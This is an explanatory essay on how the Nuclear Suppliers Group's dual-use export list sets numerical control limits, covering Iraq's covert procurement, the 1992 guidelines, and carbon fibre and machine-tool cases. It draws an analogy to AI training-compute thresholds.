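# Keeping numerical control limits current: the Nuclear Suppliers Group dual-use list and AI compute thresholds

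## Iraq's covert programme and the dual-use list of 1992

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it ships certain goods abroad. When goods have both civilian and weapons uses, governments often define the controlled versions by a number, such as a machine tool's accuracy in micrometres or a power supply's frequency in hertz. The number stays fixed while industry improves its products, so someone has to notice when it is out of date and get it changed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has faced this problem since 1992. Lawmakers have since set a similar threshold for artificial intelligence, where some duties begin once a developer has used more than a fixed amount of computation to train a model.

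The NSG is a group of 48 governments that supply nuclear materials, equipment and technology. It publishes its rules through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group describes a rather loose arrangement. Members agree guidelines by consensus, but the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law and decides its own licence applications. The group has no formal secretariat. It keeps two lists. The first covers goods made for nuclear use, and the second, which came fourteen years later, covers ordinary industrial goods that a weapons programme could also use.

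### The trigger list and the years without meetings

The older list grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Its members may not supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that it stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not define the phrase, and a group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee produced a first list of equipment in 1974. India exploded a nuclear device in May of that year with the help of Canadian and American technology. Seven suppliers, including France, which had stayed outside the treaty, began meeting in London in 1975. The group had grown to fifteen by September 1977, and the IAEA published the group's guidelines in February 1978 together with a trigger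 list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country.

Then the group stopped meeting for more than thirteen years. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history that draws on British archives, attributes this mainly to France and the Carter administration. France would not make safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear sites a condition of supply, and the Carter administration turned its attention to plutonium reprocessing, which it took to another forum. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993), the Polish diplomat who chaired the 1992 meeting, blamed the commercial interest of some suppliers. He added that the Cold War explains little, since both blocs belonged to the group and both had tried to revive it. The two accounts are compatible. Without the meetings, nobody had a forum for dealing with what British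 officials called "grey area" goods, which had respectable uses outside the nuclear field and sensitive ones within it.

Pakistan exposed the gap in dual-use export controls early. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, devices that turn mains electricity into current of a chosen frequency, for a uranium enrichment plant. Inverters also run lifts and much other machinery, and only those with a particularly high operating frequency suit enrichment. Britain decided in 1978 to control its own inverter exports and then, as Stewart recounts, approached other governments one by one, starting with five whose firms it believed made the device. Controls on such goods spread slowly and unevenly through the 1980s.

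### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had promised under the treaty not to build nuclear weapons. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in February 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear materials and admit inspectors. In April the Iraqi government denied having any material usable in weapons, but by July it had disclosed three methods of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the programme had used equipment and labour worth $5–10 billion over a decade and employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

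Much of the programme's equipment came from abroad. In the report on its eighth inspection, the IAEA (1991) described a large and highly successful procurement network. Other state bodies acted as buyers, ordering from manufacturers directly and through foreign intermediaries, and Iraqi workshops finished some of the items. To hide these purchases, the Iraqis had removed makers' name tags and filed off serial numbers. Between two inspections, somebody painted over the manufacturer's data on a machine that the inspectors had already found.

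One of the best-documented purchases is a flow-forming machine, which uses rollers to press a thick metal cylinder against a rotating core, the mandrel, until the metal becomes a thin, precise tube. Makers of missiles need such tubes, as do makers of gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study that uses trial evidence and interviews, the centrifuge programme received a machine from the German firm Leifeld in early 1988 and immediately had trouble making tubes on it. A rival German firm, H+H Metalform, which was half Iraqi-owned, persuaded the Iraqis that its model would do better. In December 1988 they signed a contract for 6.3 million Deutschmarks that also covered a computer-controlled trimming machine and an expanding mandrel. The goods travelled by truck through Turkey at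 the end of 1989.

Iraq obtained machine tools from Britain through a company it secretly controlled, which in October 1987 bought a Coventry manufacturer soon renamed Matrix Churchill. The manufacturer's computer-controlled lathes cut metal parts to complex shapes. It declared civilian uses on its licence applications, but its first shipments went to a munitions factory. By the end of 1992, according to exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*, inspectors had found 150 of its machine tools in Iraq and traced 50 of them to the missile programme. Few if any had served the centrifuge programme before the war, but of the 15 that inspectors graded, they rated 13 as "key" or "useful" for making centrifuge components.

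Matrix Churchill also made more than 600 centrifuge parts, of over 30 kinds, from Iraqi drawings. A part made to a centrifuge drawing is a very clear case of "especially designed", but the buyers concealed what the parts were for. According to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Iraq divided the components for 50 prototype centrifuges among four European firms, and the buyers requested them as samples to check the output of a particular machine tool.

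Some suppliers had little indication of what their products were for. A large west European foundry cast six heavy iron pieces for Iraq's State Electric Establishment, and at about the same time took an order for 28 more from a European company. Six of these matched the first batch exactly. The inspectors concluded that the castings included cores for the magnets of an electromagnetic enrichment plant, and that Iraqi workers had done the final machining in Iraq. The IAEA judged that the makers of the centrifuge equipment must have known what it was for or could reasonably have inferred it, but the rough castings gave no clue to their use.

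### From a workshop to a centrifuge

Iraq's purchases fit the steps of building a gas centrifuge. The main part of a centrifuge is its rotor, a thin-walled tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. Iraq wanted to make its rotors from maraging steel, an extremely strong and relatively light alloy. A flow-forming machine draws the steel into a tube, and a trimming machine cuts it to length. An electron-beam welder joins the parts, and Iraq had bought a special fixture to hold the tube during welding. A furnace with close temperature control then coats the steel evenly with oxide, because uranium hexafluoride gas corrodes bare metal. Balancing machines remove wobble that would wreck the rotor at speed, and high-frequency converters supply the current for its motor. Computer-controlled machine tools make the end caps, bearings and housings.

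The trigger list covered centrifuges but left out general-purpose versions of nearly all this equipment for making them. A government that could not buy an enrichment plant without accepting inspectors could therefore buy a good workshop and use it to make the plant. The NSG's own history gives this as a reason for the second list, saying that a country it does not name, Iraq, had sought dual-use items not covered by the guidelines in order to build trigger-list items.

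By 1991 Iraq did not yet have a centrifuge plant able to produce material for weapons. H+H, for example, had failed to make maraging-steel rotors to the required specification. The exportcontrols.info case study concludes that, had Iraq not invaded Kuwait, it would probably have had centrifuge plants by the mid-1990s able to produce material for several weapons a year. A better control list would have stopped only some of the foreign help Iraq received. Two German centrifuge experts sold it classified designs and advice. British ministers let most of the Matrix Churchill sales go ahead, and officials granted the required licences, although the intelligence services had a good idea who the true customers were.

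Other goods, though, needed no licence. Most west European governments relied on the list of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with communist countries. In *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Milhollin (1990) said that CoCom dropped thirty categories of equipment on 1 July 1990, a month before the invasion of Kuwait. These included spin-forming machines, vacuum pumps, maraging steel and a type of high-performance furnace. An American company, Consarc, had already crated a furnace of this type for Iraq, where the buyer said it would be used to make artificial limbs for war victims. The White House blocked the shipment on 19 July. Because the furnace was no longer on the list, the only legal ground for blocking it was a rule that required a licence when an exporter knew, or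 had reason to know, that the goods would be used for nuclear weapons. To use that rule, the White House had to accuse Iraq of planning to build them.

### The Warsaw guidelines

Iraq was only one cause of the dual-use list. American law had required controls on dual-use goods since 1978, and Washington had spent years urging other suppliers to follow. Carlton Thorne, the American official who later chaired the negotiations, told the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls in Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1997) that his delegation was in Stockholm on the night the Gulf War began, halfway through a tour of European capitals to win support for the idea. He believed the war created the support needed for an early agreement on a problem that was already familiar.

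With that backing, the work went quickly. Twenty-six governments met in The Hague in March 1991 and set up a working group under Thorne, which held four week-long sessions and finished at Interlaken in January 1992. The full group, by then 27 governments, adopted the result in Warsaw on 3 April. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) said in its public statement that the new list had "some 65 items". At the same meeting, all members agreed to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities before any significant new export of trigger-list goods, which settled the old dispute over France's position. The dual-use rules took effect on 1 January 1993.

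The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (1992) states the guidelines' basic principle. Suppliers should not authorise the transfer of a listed item if a state without nuclear weapons would use it to develop nuclear explosives or in fuel-cycle work that is not under safeguards. They should also generally refuse a transfer when there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to such uses or when it would be contrary to the aim of preventing proliferation. This second rule matters because buyers rarely disclose a weapons project. The licensing officer has to judge the risk, and the guidelines suggest factors to consider, including whether the equipment suits its stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing.

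Before granting a licence, the government should obtain a written statement from the end-user specifying what the goods are for and where they will be located. It should also obtain a written assurance that neither the goods nor "any replica" of them will be used for a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded fuel cycle. The assurance covers replicas because a buyer may copy a machine after acquiring one. If the first buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the goods should go to a third country only with the original supplier's prior consent.

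Members also follow a no-undercut rule, which protects honest suppliers from their competitors. When a member refuses a licence, it notifies the others, and they undertake not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused. A second government may still approve the transfer after the consultation, but a buyer refused by one member can no longer get a licence from another without the first government's knowledge.

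### Why a dual-use item needs a number

Officials apply the trigger list by asking whether an item was especially designed or prepared to process, use or produce fissile material. A centrifuge rotor meets that test whatever its dimensions. The test doesn't work for a lathe, because a lathe isn't designed for a particular product, and the same one may turn parts for diesel engines in one factory and centrifuge housings in another. The lathes that concern a licensing officer differ from the thousands that do not in how well they perform, and performance has to be written as a value. A control parameter is a measurable property of this kind, with the value that decides whether a product is on the list. The 1992 entry for flow-forming machines, for instance, combined a count of coordinated axes with a range of diameters for the mandrels.

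Under the list's general notes, an entry without specifications covers all varieties of the item. An entry that read only "machine tools" would have sent every machine tool order in 27 countries to a licensing office. In April 1991, Britain's trade ministry objected to draft controls on computer-controlled machine tools that were close to this broad, and wanted them limited to the types essential for making weapons, according to the archive summary *Pages 12-26 from FCO 177-94* (2023). *Pages 262-264 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023) records that the Ministry of Defence asked for wider coverage before it accepted a compromise at Interlaken. Numerical limits are convenient for this kind of bargaining because ministries can raise or lower them by small amounts.

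A numerical limit can become outdated as commercial technology improves. A level of accuracy that only a few firms could offer in 1992 may since have become standard, so that the entry now covers ordinary trade. The trigger list is less exposed to this problem, since a rotor made for a centrifuge in 1992 would still be on it today for the same reason. The NSG intends its dual-use entries to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". Commercial progress can make an item less controllable, because a licence can affect who obtains a product only while supply is limited.

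Other export-control arrangements share this difficulty or try to avoid it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, which Lipson (1999) dates to July 1996, keeps similar lists, many of them numerical, for arms and for industrial goods with military uses. Catch-all controls don't use numerical limits. The NSG added them to its guidelines in 2004, and they require an exporter to get a licence even for an unlisted item when it is or may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. This extended the kind of rule that stopped the Consarc furnaces to every supplier in the group. But catch-all controls work only when somebody knows or suspects the end use, and the foundry that cast Iraq's magnet cores might well have believed in good faith that it needed no licence.

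In AI, the number is training compute, the total number of operations that computers carry out to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind used in scientific calculation. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Regulators care about what somebody could do with the product, but that is much harder to measure in advance, so they measure training compute, just as they measure the accuracy of a lathe.

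## Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit

Whoever writes a control-list entry has to pick, from a product's dozens of measurable properties, the few that matter to a weapons programme, and then set a limit for each. The 1992 dual-use list, in the text the IAEA published, does this in several ways, and the method used affects how soon an entry goes out of date.

### How an entry is built

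A few entries have no number. Chlorine trifluoride, a very reactive gas, is on the list in any amount. The simplest numerical entries have a single limit. Cells that make fluorine by electrolysis, for example, are on the list if they produce more than 250 grams an hour. The entry for maraging steel, the alloy Iraq wanted for its centrifuge rotors, covers steel "capable of" a tensile strength of 2,050 megapascals or more, before or after heat treatment, though it leaves out small pieces. Without that wording, a supplier could have shipped the steel soft, with no licence, and left the buyer to harden it.

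Other entries apply only when a product meets several conditions. An isostatic press, which uses gas or liquid to squeeze a workpiece equally from all sides, is on the 1992 list if it can reach 69 megapascals and has a chamber more than 152 millimetres across. A press with a 150-millimetre chamber needs no licence, whatever its pressure. Some presses have a furnace inside the pressure vessel, so a note specifies that the smaller of the two diameters counts.

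The entry for pulsed carbon dioxide lasers shows why drafters use joint conditions, since no power limit alone could separate the lasers that suit uranium enrichment from those that factories use to cut and weld. It covers lasers with an average power above 500 watts, more than 250 pulses a second, pulses shorter than 200 nanoseconds and a wavelength between 9,000 and 11,000 nanometres. The factory lasers have powers of 1 to 5 kilowatts, two to ten times the limit. According to a note, the entry is not meant to cover them, and they fall outside it because their beams are continuous or their pulses last longer than 200 nanoseconds.

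Some entries set both a minimum and a maximum. Hollow tungsten cylinders are listed if they weigh more than 20 kilograms and have an inside diameter between 100 and 300 millimetres. Crucibles that resist molten uranium or plutonium are listed, for most of the materials named, if they hold between 150 millilitres and 8 litres. Such a range describes the size of a particular part, and commercial progress has little effect on it because a wider cylinder is no better than a narrow one.

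A ceiling can also mark the point above which a different test applies. Flash X-ray generators, which photograph the inside of an explosive experiment, have one test for peak energies from 500,000 to 25 million electronvolts and another above that. The test for the lower range combines energy and charge in one figure of merit, K = 1,700 × V^2.65 × Q, where V is the peak energy in millions of electronvolts and Q is the charge in coulombs. The entry applies when K is at least 0.25. Doubling the energy cuts the charge needed to reach that value to about a sixth, so the formula allows for a machine that makes up for weakness in one property with strength in the other.

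Finally, many entries exempt civilian products by name. The 1992 list exempts beryllium windows for X-ray machines, robots for car paint-spraying booths and the large superconducting magnets in hospital scanners. A magnet can be shipped separately from its scanner if the export papers identify it as part of one. Read literally, the beryllium entry also covered some gemstones, because they are compounds of the metal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) exempt emeralds and aquamarines. Exemptions help only the trades that somebody has thought of, but they leave the limit unchanged for everyone else.

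### "Significant" and "controllable"

According to the 2026 IAEA document, an item on the NSG list must be both "significant", meaning it would make a real difference to a weapons programme, and "controllable", which depends on limited supply.

A well-chosen numerical limit covers products that a weapons programme needs and that a licensing system can keep from buyers. Ordinary steel is indispensable to a programme, but no licensing system could keep it from a buyer. A rare instrument with a single maker may be easy to control but of no use to the programme.

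### How long a limit lasts

A simple model shows how a limit becomes outdated. Take a property where more is better, such as strength or power. (For machining error, where less is better, the same reasoning works with the inverse.) Let L be the limit, R the performance that a weapons programme requires, and C the performance that ordinary commercial products reach. The limit works while C < L ≤ R, because ordinary products then need no licence and anything good enough for the programme needs one.

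Suppose that commercial performance grows by a factor g each year, so that after t years it stands at C × g^t. The limit stops working when this figure reaches L, which happens after

t = ln(L/C) / ln(g) years.

If the drafters set L at twice C, the limit lasts 35 years when products improve by 2% a year, about seven years at 10%, and less than two years at 50%. Each further doubling of L adds only the same number of years. Because L must not rise above R, the longest a limit can last is ln(R/C) / ln(g). Once C has reached R, no value of L works.

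An entry can fail in two ways. It is over-inclusive when C reaches L, because it then covers many products that pose little risk, and licensing officers spend their time on ordinary trade. When L is above R, the entry is under-inclusive, and a programme can buy what it needs just below the limit without a licence. Governments that raise a limit to relieve their exporters fix over-inclusion, but they cause under-inclusion if the new limit is above R. An entry has both faults when R < L ≤ C. Exporters then have to apply for licences to sell ordinary goods, while the programme can use slightly worse goods that don't need one.

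If an entry has several limits and a product must meet all of them, the entry doesn't cover ordinary products at least until they pass the last limit. Industrial carbon dioxide lasers had already passed the power limit in 1992, but the entry still didn't cover them because they had not passed the pulse limit. If meeting any one limit is enough, the entry starts to cover ordinary products as soon as they pass one. The drawback of requiring all the limits is that a product that falls just short of one is not controlled at all, as with the press with the 150-millimetre chamber.

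### Whether the requirement is fixed

This model's weakest assumption is that R is fixed. The United States built its first nuclear weapons in 1945, several years before engineers demonstrated a numerically controlled machine tool. The 1992 entry covers only machine tools that can be fitted with this kind of electronic control, so none of the lathes and mills of 1945 would have needed a licence. Skilled machinists, hand finishing and a willingness to scrap bad parts made up for what the machines could not do.

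A programme that cannot get one material can also change its design to use another. The IAEA text of 1992 includes tools for forming bellows, the short flexible sections of a centrifuge rotor, and lists three kinds of material for the bellows: high-strength aluminium alloys, maraging steel and high-strength fibre. The quality of fibre a programme "requires" therefore depends partly on which metals it can obtain.

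Quantity can also make up for quality. The list covers electromagnetic isotope separators, the machines Iraq was building with its cast-iron magnet cores, if their ion beam current is 50 milliamperes or more. According to a note to the entry, a single 50-milliampere source would produce less than 3 grams of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium, so producing a kilogram a year would take more than 300 of them. One such machine is almost harmless, and the limit makes sense only as a precaution against a buyer who collects or copies them in large numbers.

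It is more realistic to treat R as a slope. The poorer the equipment, the slower and more expensive the programme becomes, and suppliers set the limit where they judged that further delay was not worth the licensing. The values look like such judgements. The press limits of 69 megapascals and 152 millimetres are 10,000 pounds per square inch and 6 inches, and the steel limit is 300,000 pounds per square inch. Physical requirements would be unlikely to fall on round imperial numbers so often.

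On this view, a limit may add cost and delay without preventing anything. That is consistent with the guidelines, which apply to goods that could make a "major contribution" to a weapons programme, a weaker test than being necessary to one. Delay can still decide the outcome, as it did in Iraq, where war came before the centrifuge programme had succeeded. But technical problems caused much of that delay, and it is hard to attribute a large share of it to export licensing.

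### Carbon fibre

Carbon fibre is a good example because manufacturers publish the figures and the limits have stayed the same. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group text of 2023 both repeat the 1992 values. Manufacturers set the fibre in resin to make parts that are stiff, strong and very light. A centrifuge rotor needs such a material because a heavier wall is under more stress as it spins. The relevant measure is therefore strength or stiffness relative to weight.

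The list therefore uses two ratios, both measured in metres. Specific tensile strength is the stress at which the fibre breaks, divided by the fibre's weight per unit of volume. It equals the length of fibre that could hang from one end before breaking under its own weight. Specific modulus is Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, divided by the same weight per unit of volume. A carbon fibre is on the list if it has a specific modulus of at least 12.7 million metres or a specific tensile strength of at least 235,000 metres. A glass fibre is on the list only if it meets both of its limits, which are lower.

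For T300, a standard grade from the Japanese company Toray, Toray (2025) gives a modulus of 230 gigapascals, a tensile strength of 3,530 megapascals and a density of 1.76 grams per cubic centimetre. A cubic metre has a mass of 1,760 kilograms and so weighs about 17,260 newtons. Dividing 230 billion by 17,260 gives a specific modulus of 13.3 million metres, 5% above the limit. Dividing 3.53 billion by the same weight gives a specific strength of 204,500 metres, 13% below the limit. T300 is therefore on the list only because of its stiffness, and it would not be controlled if the entry joined its two conditions with "and", as the entry for glass does.

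The same sum, with figures from Toray's *Carbon Fiber Card*, gives these results for a wider set of grades:

| Grade | Maker's class | Specific modulus (million m) | Specific tensile strength (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Limit since 1992* | | *12.7* | *235,000* |
| T300 | Standard modulus | 13.3 | 204,500 |
| T700G | Standard modulus | 13.6 | 277,600 |
| T800S | Intermediate modulus | 16.7 | 333,100 |
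| T1000G | Intermediate modulus | 16.7 | 360,900 |
| M55J | High modulus | 28.8 | 214,600 |
| M60J | High modulus | 31.1 | 201,800 |

All six grades are on the list. M60J, the stiffest, has a modulus nearly two and a half times the limit, but its specific strength is lower than T300's. This is a reason to join the conditions with "or", because requiring both would have left M60J and T300 off the list.

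Standard fibre had already passed the modulus limit by 1992. Toray describes T300 as its baseline fibre, with a 40-year production history, which puts it on the market by the mid-1980s. If its stiffness has not changed much since, C was about 13.3 million metres when the NSG adopted an L of 12.7 million. The formula then gives a negative lifetime, so the limit was over-inclusive from the day it took effect. However, Toray's figures are averages, and a standard fibre a few per cent less stiff or slightly denser would have fallen just below the limit. The strength limit left more room, and T300 still falls short of it. T700G, a stronger fibre in the same class, reaches the strength limit, but that made no difference to licensing because its stiffness had already put it on the list.

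The fibre was already in ordinary use. According to the National Research Council's *High Performance Synthetic Fibers for Composites* (1992), its first large market had been sports goods such as tennis rackets, fishing rods and golf shafts, and that market was close to saturation. The entry covers continuous fibre, yarn and tape, so the burden fell on makers who sold fibre by the spool. It left out rackets and the chopped fibre that industry mixed into plastics for electrical shielding.

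The negotiators may have accepted this knowingly. The 1992 list also covers composite tubes with an inside diameter of 75 to 400 millimetres, the same range as for rotor mandrels, if they contain any carbon fibre above the limits. This suggests that the drafters thought standard fibre was good enough for a rotor. If so, R was no higher than C, and no value of L could have separated them. Suppliers had to either require licences for ordinary fibre or leave some fibre that was good enough for a rotor uncontrolled. Alternatively, the negotiators may have simply copied a round figure from an older list in imperial units, since 12.7 million metres is exactly 500 million inches.

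The world uses far more carbon fibre than it did in 1992. The National Research Council's *High-Performance Structural Fibers for Advanced Polymer Matrix Composites* (2005) traces this growth to the end of the Cold War. The US Defense Department's use fell by 60% in 1990, just after makers had built new plants to supply it. With demand at less than half of capacity, they cut prices and looked for civilian customers. World shipments rose from 13 million pounds in 1992 to 26 million in 1997, when sports equipment took 35% of the total and the Defense Department 5%. By 2004 the market had passed 40 million pounds, which implies growth of about 10% a year since 1992. The Council had predicted in 1992 that carbon fibre would become economic for some uses in fields such as cars and civil engineering at $5 to $8 a pound, and the price of standard fibre fell as low as $5.25 in 2003.

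The lifetime formula misses this kind of change because it tracks only the performance of ordinary products. An entry that already covers those products becomes more burdensome as sales grow, even if the products never improve.

Carbon fibre nevertheless stayed fairly controllable, at least until the mid-2000s. Three Japanese companies, Toray, Toho and Mitsubishi, held almost 80% of world capacity for the main type of fibre in 2004. Only one of the plants that the National Research Council listed at the end of that year was outside the NSG's member countries. It was in Taiwan and had about 5% of the capacity. Governments could still monitor most of the fibre as it left the factory, although following it through distributors and workshops would have been harder. An entry can therefore cover a lot of innocent trade and still affect who gets the product, which may be why the group has kept this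 one. Between 2019 and 2023 it raised the maximum diameter for composite tubes from 400 to 650 millimetres and added a maximum wall thickness. The tube entry refers directly to the fibre limits, so the members who revised it almost certainly knew about them.

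## Measuring machine tools against the limit

A licensing officer can check carbon fibre against the list with a calculator, using the strength and stiffness on the maker's data sheet. Machine tools are harder to classify because their measured accuracy depends on the test method. Room temperature, slide speed and the formula for combining the readings can each change the result, and the limits are only a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

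### How a machine follows a curve

A numerically controlled machine tool follows a program that gives a series of positions. Motors drive the machine's slides towards each position while sensors measure how far the slides have moved. Each independent direction of movement is called an axis. On a basic lathe, the workpiece spins and the tool moves on two axes, along the workpiece and in towards its centre. On a milling machine, the tool spins. Milling machines usually have three straight-line axes, and more versatile models add two rotary axes that tilt and turn the workpiece or the tool.

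A machine drilling a row of holes can finish one movement before it starts the next, but to cut a curve it has to move at least two axes together and keep adjusting their relative speeds. The dual-use list's term for this is "contouring control". A machine that can contour on five axes at once can hold its tool at the right angle to a surface that curves in two directions, such as that of a turbine blade. It can also finish a complicated part without anyone having to unclamp and reposition it, which would add a new error each time.

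A nuclear weapons programme needs precision machining for centrifuge components and for the curved metal parts of the weapon. Makers of jet engines, artificial joints and plastic moulds need it too. The American programme built its weapons in 1945 without numerical control, but a good modern machine spoils less metal, which matters a great deal when the metal is enriched uranium.

### Two numbers that have not moved

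Positioning accuracy is how closely a moving axis reaches its programmed position. The 1992 text that the IAEA published covers lathes and milling machines if their positioning accuracy along a straight axis is better than 6 micrometres, and grinding machines if it is better than 4 micrometres. Since a smaller error is better, governments relax a limit by lowering the number.

The IAEA's 2019 text has the same two values, 6 and 4 micrometres, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group had carried out what it calls a complete revision of both its lists between 2010 and 2013. The group's July 2023 text has them too. In April 2026 the IAEA published a new consolidated text, INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2, with the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two values very probably still stand. The group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) lists no changes to machine tools. For 2025, a presentation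 the group gave in May 2026 lists only a change to turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by expanding it. A Czech draft decree of 2025 that copies the list also has the same values.

Members have rewritten most of the entry around them, however:

| Test | 1992 text | 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a straight axis, turning and milling | Better than 6 µm, with an exemption from 5 µm | Better than 6 µm |
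| Accuracy on a straight axis, grinding | Better than 4 µm | Better than 4 µm |
| Two or more contouring rotary axes | Turning, milling and grinding | Milling and grinding |
| Five or more axes contouring together | No such test for these machines | Milling and grinding |
| Accuracy of a rotary axis | Better than 0.001° | None |
| Wobble of the spindle in one turn | Less than 0.6 µm | None |
| Water-jet, laser and electron-beam cutters | On the list if they have two accurate rotary axes | Not in the entry |
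| Precision spindles, slideways and position sensors sold separately | On the list | Not in the entry |

The exemption in the first row came from a note in the 1992 text. The note excluded a lathe or milling machine from the 6-micrometre test if its accuracy "along one linear axis" was 5 micrometres or worse. Read literally, this exempted a lathe with one axis at 4 micrometres and another at 7, as well as a lathe with both axes at 5.5. The 2019 text has the same 6-micrometre limit but no such note. It covers a machine if any linear axis is better than 6 micrometres, so the accuracy test now covers more machines, including both of these lathes.

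Both texts cover any machine that "can be equipped" for contouring, so a seller cannot avoid a licence by shipping the machine without its electronics.

The tests for rotary axes and for five axes overlap, because an ordinary five-axis milling machine has two rotary axes. They differ for a hexapod, a machine that moves its tool on six legs of changing length. A hexapod can tilt the tool in any direction without a rotary axis, and a note in the 2019 text confirms that the five-axis test includes it. A second slide parallel to the first doesn't add to the axis count, nor does a second chuck that holds the same workpiece from the other end. A rotary axis counts even if it cannot turn a full circle.

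Neither of these tests involves accuracy, so a small five-axis milling machine is on the list even if its positioning is poor. Members exempt long milling machines, such as those that cut aircraft parts, if the main axis has more than 2 metres of travel and its accuracy is worse than 30 micrometres. They also exempt some machines used in particular trades: small lathes that can only machine bar stock up to 42 millimetres across, and special-purpose machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or extruder worms.

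An axis count is also hard to revise. A committee can move an accuracy limit from 6 micrometres to 5.5 and release a few models from control. Raising the axis count from five to six would change little, because the rotary-axis test would still cover nearly all the same machines. Removing both tests would release every five-axis machine not accurate enough to be covered by the accuracy limit, from cheap workshop models upwards.

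### The test, step by step

The 1992 list used a test from a draft standard by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and later versions cite the 1988 edition, ISO 230-2. The list also sets its own conditions, which were almost identical in 1992 and 2019.

For 12 hours before testing, the machine and the measuring equipment stay at the same room temperature and the slides run back and forth as they will during the measurements. Temperature matters because a metre of steel grows by about 11 micrometres for each degree of warming, nearly twice the limit for a lathe. Mains voltage may vary by no more than 10%. The measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the tester expects the machine to be, so a machine expected to reach 6 micrometres needs an instrument accurate to 1.5 micrometres.

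The tester then moves one axis from one end of its travel to the other at its fastest speed, with the other axes parked halfway. The slide stops at a series of target positions, and at each one the tester records the deviation, which is the gap between the slide's actual position and the target. Under the ISO method, the tester repeats the run, normally five times in each direction, because a slide that approaches from the left may not stop exactly where it does from the right.

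For each target and direction, the tester works out the average deviation, x̄, and the standard deviation, s, which describes how widely the repeated readings scatter. Positioning accuracy, A, is the width of a band that contains all the averages with an allowance for scatter:

A = max(x̄ + k × s) − min(x̄ − k × s)

The maximum and minimum are taken over all targets and both directions. The value of k is 3 in the 1988 edition and has been 2 since the 1997 edition.

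If a machine's average deviations run from −1.5 to +1.5 micrometres and its standard deviation is 0.6 micrometres throughout, its accuracy with k = 3 is 3.3 + 3.3 = 6.6 micrometres. That is above the 6-micrometre limit, so the machine needs no licence. With k = 2, its accuracy is 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4 micrometres, which puts it on the list.

Replacing the old edition with a newer one would therefore tighten the control unless members also lowered the numerical limit. They could not work out the right limit by arithmetic alone, because the conversion depends on how much of a machine's error is scatter. A machine at 6 micrometres under the 1988 formula would be at 4 under the later one if all its error were scatter, but would stay at 6 if none were. Real machines fall in between, so any new limit would release some models from control and bring others under it. This may be one reason members kept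 an old edition for so long, since changing it would have reopened the argument over which machines to control.

ISO has withdrawn its *Acceptance code for machine tools* (1988). The standards seller Accuris lists British versions of the 1997, 2006 and 2014 editions in *25.080.01*. The latest of these, BSI's *Test code for machine tools* (2014), is current, with a 2016 amendment. A manufacturer that tests to the current edition for its customers has to calculate a second figure for the licensing office. It can usually use the same readings if it ran the test under the control list's conditions.

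The Czech draft shows the problem with updating the reference edition but not the limit. The State Office for Nuclear Safety's *Decree amending Decree No 376/2016 on dual-use items in the nuclear area* (2025) applies the 2014 edition to lathes and milling machines but leaves their limit at 6 micrometres. For grinding machines, it combines the 4-micrometre limit with the 1988 edition, but its exemption for jig grinders, which finish holes very precisely, uses the 2014 edition. The office may have been following a 2024 change by the group, or it may have modernised the reference itself. Either way, the example machine above would need a licence under the Czech wording but not under the 2023 NSG text.

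Even with one edition, a result near the limit is uncertain. An instrument that only just meets the four-to-one rule could be out by 1.5 micrometres, and a machine's behaviour also changes over time. Dashtizadeh, Longstaff and Fletcher (2025), in *Uncertainty analysis of positioning deviations of machine tools' linear axes*, used a year of laser measurements of one machine tool to estimate the uncertainty at each target position. The list makes no allowance for this uncertainty, so it covers a machine measured at 5.9 micrometres but not one measured at 6.0.

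### Testing a model instead of a machine

Testing every machine this way would be slow, so the list lets a manufacturer establish a "stated" accuracy for a whole model. The manufacturer chooses five machines of that model, tests every linear axis under the 1988 edition and averages the five results for each axis. If the national authorities accept the averages, the manufacturer can use them for every machine of that model.

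Averaging makes licensing predictable, but it lets some machines that are more accurate than the limit be exported without a licence. Suppose five lathes of one model score 5.6, 5.9, 6.1, 6.3 and 6.6 micrometres on their most accurate axis. The average is 6.1, so the model needs no licence, although two of the five would have been on the list if tested separately. A buyer who ordered several could test them and keep the best for demanding work. The 2019 text also has no rule on how the manufacturer picks its five machines, so it is up to the authorities to object to a sample chosen to suit the manufacturer.

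A manufacturer may also improve a model after testing it, so the list has a reporting band just outside the limit. If an unlisted lathe or milling machine has a stated accuracy of 8 micrometres or better on any axis, the builder should have to reaffirm the figure every 18 months. For grinding machines the threshold is 6 micrometres or better.

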